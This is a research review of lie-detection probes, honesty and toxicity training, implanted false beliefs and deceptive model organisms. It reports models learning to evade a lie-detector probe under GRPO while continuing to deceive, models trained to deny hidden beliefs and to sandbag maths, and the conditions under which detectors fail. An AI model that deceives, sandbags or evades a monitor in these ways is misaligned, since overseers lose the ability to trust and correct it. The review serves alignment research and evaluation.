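Probes can detect signs of lying in a model's activations, so a developer might use one to decide which replies to reward. The model may then learn to evade the probe and keep lying. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests when this happens, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B.

The dataset has about 65,000 examples. Each consists of a prompt that states several facts, a user's question, a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one example, the prompt for an app's assistant includes a log entry about a glitch that recommended unsuitable content to children. The company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply describes the glitch, and the deceptive one denies any incident.

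Cundy and Gleave trained a probe on 5% of the examples, using the correct labels, and then used it to help label the rest. They assumed that cheap human labellers would prefer a pleasing lie unless the probe flagged it. They therefore scored an undetected lie at 2 points, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1. Under the standard formula for turning scores into preferences, an undetected lie beats the truth 73% of the time, so the labels still reward lies that the probe misses. A detected lie beats the truth 12% of the time. (The paper says 5%, but that would need a gap of three points instead of two.)

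They trained some models with DPO and others with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several of the model's own replies to each prompt. GPT-4o, which agreed with human labels 91% of the time, then judged whether the trained models' replies were deceptive. Three of the models gave these results on 100 prompts:

| Algorithm | Lies the probe caught during labelling | Deceptive replies after training |
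|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception jumped to more than 85% of the model's replies once the probe caught fewer than about 70–75% of lies. With DPO, deception rose gradually as the probe got worse and stayed below 25% at realistic catch rates.

The labels suggest that the GRPO models learned which lies the probe missed. If the probe catches a share $t$ of lies, a lie beats the truth in $0.73(1-t)+0.12t$ of the pairs, which is less than half once $t$ exceeds about 38%. At a catch rate of 57%, lies chosen at random would have lost to the truth more often than they won. The model that lied 93% of the time must therefore have favoured lies that the probe tended to miss, and almost all of its replies did score below the probe's threshold. DPO gives a model less opportunity to learn this because it trains on one fixed pair per prompt,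 rather than scoring several versions of a lie that the model has generated.

The penalty for moving away from the starting model also mattered. When the probe caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought the GRPO model's deception close to zero, while a weak one left about 90% of its replies deceptive and undetected. When the probe caught about 90%, the penalty mattered much less, and with DPO it made no significant difference. A strong penalty presumably helps only if the starting model is mostly honest, as this Llama model was after Meta's training.

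Evasion was also incomplete. Many deceptive replies scored below the threshold but well above truthful ones, so a lower threshold would have caught them, though with more false alarms.

The study is less informative about honesty than its title suggests. A reply counts as deceptive if it contradicts the prompt, so the label depends on the reply's text rather than on what the model believes. The model probably believes what its prompt says, but the study didn't check. The probe also scored every reply using the original model's activations, even after training. A trained model could therefore evade the probe only by changing its wording, and the experiment couldn't test whether a model would learn to disguise its own activations.

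### A toxicity probe inside preference training

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried a similar approach with DPO on Gemma-3-1B, a small model with no alignment training. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. A probe scored the replies for toxicity, and for each comment the least toxic reply became the preferred response and the most toxic became the rejected one. For comparison, they also built pairs with ten probes and with an ordinary text classifier.

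They then tested whether probes could still recognise toxic replies from the trained model's activations, using both probes that had played no part in the model's training and new ones trained afterwards. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random toxic reply above a random civil one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before training, 23% of replies were toxic.

| Source of the labels | Toxic replies after training | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, new probes |
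|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The probes closed 35–39% of the toxicity headroom, and the text classifier closed 52%. Toxicity stayed easier to detect in the models that learned from probe labels. If those models had learned to hide it, one would expect it to be harder to detect.

Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training with a probe encourages the model to keep the features that the probe reads. This is doubtful, because DPO uses only pairs of texts, whichever tool chose them, and the probe scored replies that the model wrote before training. The text classifier may instead have removed more of the blatant toxicity and left replies that were harder to recognise as toxic. The result may also be noise, because it comes from a single training run and 100 test prompts, on which the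 models differ by only three or four toxic replies.

A second experiment added the probe's score to the loss during supervised fine-tuning on toxic comments. Because training adjusts the activations that the probe reads, this gives the model a direct way to evade the probe. Toxicity rose from 22% to 35%, compared with 38% without the probe. The probes used in training became slightly less accurate, with AUCs of 0.942–0.958 compared with 0.974 without probe training, which may reflect some evasion. New probes still reached AUCs of at least 0.957.

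### Why the lie detector led to evasion

These results don't establish that honesty training encourages evasion while harmlessness training doesn't. Cundy and Gleave's labels favoured an undetected lie over the truth, whereas nothing in the toxicity experiments favoured an undetected insult over a civil reply. Cundy and Gleave also saw widespread evasion only with GRPO, which Wehner and Fritz didn't try. Both studies used DPO, which left most replies truthful in the first and civil in the second. A fairer comparison would use GRPO to train for both honesty and harmlessness, and would assume that labellers like an undetected insult as much as an undetected lie.

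Researchers can notice evasion more easily when training against toxicity than when training against lying. Wehner and Fritz could count toxic replies with a text classifier, regardless of what the probes showed. Cundy and Gleave could count lies only because the prompts contained the truth. If a model lied about its own goals, researchers would have no such record, and a lower detector score could mean that the model had become either more honest or better at evading the detector.

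### Whether training changed a belief

Asking a model the same question again is not enough to check whether its belief has changed. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) propose three measures of how deeply a model believes something, which they tested on false facts they had implanted in Llama 3.3 70B. One of these false facts was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

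1. **Generality** is whether the model uses the fact when nobody asks about it. They had the model write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.
2. **Robustness** is whether the belief survives a challenge. They told the model that its training had included something false and asked for its real view, had it look for errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had another model argue against it for four turns.
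3. **Internal representation** is whether the model's activations on the false statement resemble its activations on true ones. They tested this with probes.

One study compared three ways of implanting a fact in a model. The first and simplest was a persuasive system prompt. The second, mechanistic editing, changes the weights that seem to store a particular fact. The third was fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as if the fact were true. These were mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

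| Method | Generality | Robustness | Standard truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | High for most facts | Often collapsed under challenge | Classed most of the false facts as true |
| Mechanistic editing | Low | Low | Weak results |
| Synthetic documents | High for most facts | High for most facts | Classed most of the false facts as true |

Results from the prompted model show the risk of relying on one measure. The model used the false fact in related tasks, and a truth probe classified the fact as true, but the model often abandoned it under pressure, so the prompt had probably not changed its underlying belief. Models fine-tuned on synthetic documents often defended the false fact and tried to persuade their opponent. Asking a different model, Qwen3-32B, to reason for longer also made little difference to what it believed after such training.

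Plausibility also mattered, as synthetic documents worked well for conceivable events, such as a golfer turning down a new league, but less well for claims that contradict basic science. A model trained on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to find mistakes in a text. This model doesn't clearly believe or disbelieve the claim, and a yes-or-no honesty label would hide that.

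Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter probe test on a smaller Llama model. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, then searched for any direction in the activations that separated false from true, testing each one on a fact left out of the search. These probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but they missed all the synthetic-document facts about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. A probe can also separate the two groups without detecting disbelief. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have responded to that.

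The same measures could show whether factuality training changes what a model believes. For example, if DPO has trained a model to answer that Ma was born in Paris, a researcher could ask it to plan a tour of famous musicians' birthplaces in Paris and check whether the tour includes his. The DPO studies of factuality mostly measured whether answers were correct, so it is unclear how widely the model uses what it learned.

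### Models that may only appear to lie

Researchers usually test lie detectors and honesty training on models they have trained to deceive. If such training works like the synthetic documents did, the model may come to believe the false statement, in which case it isn't lying. It may instead learn to produce the statement by reflex, with no belief behind it, which isn't lying either.

Cooney and colleagues, at AISI, reviewed seven families of publicly available models of this kind and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. For three, the developers had checked only that the unwanted behaviour appeared. The best evidence came from models trained to act as if they knew the user's gender while denying that they did. Even there, an earlier model that was supposed to treat the user as female assumed the user was male 23% of the time when a new test required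 an assumption about gender.

Cooney and colleagues then built 13 models with better evidence of belief, using Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They described a hidden behaviour, such as deliberately doing badly at maths, in a system prompt and collected the model's reasoning and replies. They kept only examples whose reasoning clearly stated the belief, and fine-tuned the model on them without the prompt. The resulting models state the belief in their reasoning but deny it in their answers.

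Reasoning can also be a trained reflex, so the researchers checked whether the models used the belief on unfamiliar tasks. One task was to translate a sentence about a trip to a bakery into French, where the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. The gender models acted on their hidden belief in 60% of such cases with Qwen 3.5 and 78% with Qwen 3.6. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. A model that holds the belief needn't score 100%, since it can often answer such questions without using it.

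Detectors that had worked on prompted lies did much worse on these models. The scores below are medians of balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies labeled honest. Guessing gives 0.50.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
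| Classifier on answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A fourth detector, a judge model that read the reasoning as well as the reply, scored 0.82 on trained lies. This score overstates how well it detects lies, because the researchers had selected examples whose reasoning revealed the lying model's belief.

The low scores have more than one cause. When the researchers used a prompt instead of training to produce the gender behaviour, the "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, so fine-tuning probably lowered its score. The other two detectors in the table stayed near chance, which suggests that they couldn't detect this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The thresholds also contributed. The probe on the reply had an AUC of 0.75 on trained lies, so it still tended to rank lies above honest replies even though its yes-or-no classifications were almost useless.

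All four detectors tended to do better on prompted lies in more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41–0.71 across 31 models. Nobody knows whether this holds for trained lies, since the 13 models trained to lie are all the same size, 27 billion parameters.

### Detectors that learn one kind of lie

A detector might do better if it learned from lies that models tell without special training. In an Anthropic study, *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings. They identified lies much as MASK does, by comparing neutral answers with answers under pressure. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied.

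The detectors' AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 after fine-tuning on the kinds of lie used in training. It reached only about 0.70–0.75 on other kinds, barely better than prompting the model without fine-tuning, and more training didn't help. Learning to detect one false claim of inability helped with another, but learning to detect factual lies didn't help with role-play. Surface similarity predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories of lie did, so the detectors had apparently learned what each setting looked like.

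Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached 0.98–0.99 without any fine-tuning. Models also did better when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked whether they themselves had lied. Qwen's scores don't show that it can inspect its own beliefs, because some conversations contained an explicit instruction to lie, and a reader who sees that instruction can easily spot the lie.

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor transfer. A model may have no access to the real reason for its answer, so it can't report it. Some of the labelled lies may be reflexes, such as agreeing with whatever the user suggests. The pressure may also have changed the model's belief, in which case the detector learned to detect a change of context. They suggest that detectors for harmful text might fail in the same way on unfamiliar kinds of harm, but they didn't test this.

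### How bad labels mislead in both directions

When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their labels with full information about each case, about a quarter of the labels changed. In cases where a model favoured its own earlier statements, 46% changed. This many labelling errors can make a detector look worse or better than it is.

Suppose a dataset labels 100 role-play replies as lies, but the model believed 40 of them while playing the part. A perfect lie detector would flag the other 60 and appear to miss 40% of lies. A detector that only recognised role-play would flag all 100 and appear perfect. Published scores may therefore be too low for good lie detectors and too high for tools that don't detect lying at all.

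Claims about honesty training are uncertain for the same reason. If a deceptive model becomes more truthful after training, it may have stopped lying, or it may have recovered a fact that earlier training had overwritten. If the training appears to fail, the model may have had no hidden belief to reveal. Both doubts apply to Anthropic's earlier work training deliberately dishonest models to be honest.

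Confessions can also mislead. Llama 3.3 70B, the base for many of these deceptive models, falsely confessed in 17.5–20% of answers to four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained it to have. The two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. A confession after honesty training is therefore weaker evidence from a Llama model than from a Qwen model.

Some published figures also contain ordinary errors. An earlier study reported that a probe caught 96% of lies in a role-playing test while flagging about 1% of honest replies. When Cooney and colleagues corrected how the code set the threshold, the catch rate fell to 73.2%. They also checked a dataset that labels a model as lying if it answers a hazardous question correctly in neutral settings but wrongly when the request sounds harmful. Some of the answers labelled as lies may have been correct, because a model without refusal training disagreed with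 the answer marked correct in 34% of those cases, compared with 13% of the cases labelled as honest.

Harmlessness labels also contain mistakes, but a second reader can usually find them by reading the request and the reply, whereas checking an honesty label may require new experiments on the model.

### What to check after training

For toxicity and refusal:

- Test the model under several conditions, including disguised requests, long conversations and prompts that look like ordinary use. A single average can hide a condition in which it behaves badly.
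- Score the replies with a classifier or human raters that had no role in the training.
- Count unusable replies and refusals of harmless requests separately from safe, helpful answers.
- If a probe helped to choose the training examples, train a new one on the finished model. A fall in the old probe's score alone doesn't show that toxicity has fallen.

For factual accuracy:

- Use the fact in a task that doesn't mention it, then challenge the model's answer.
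- Report informative answers separately, and include surprising claims that are true.

For honesty:

- Establish what the model believes before testing whether it lies. Ask neutrally several times, and add a task that depends on the belief without asking about it.
- Leave out cases where the belief is unclear, and report how many there were.
- Have people check a sample of the labels against the full conversations.
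- Test any lie detector on kinds of lie that it didn't learn from, and compare it with simply asking a strong model whether the reply was a lie.
- Keep at least one detector out of training. If the training detector's score improves and the other's doesn't, suspect evasion.
- Count lies, evasions and honest answers separately, before and after training.
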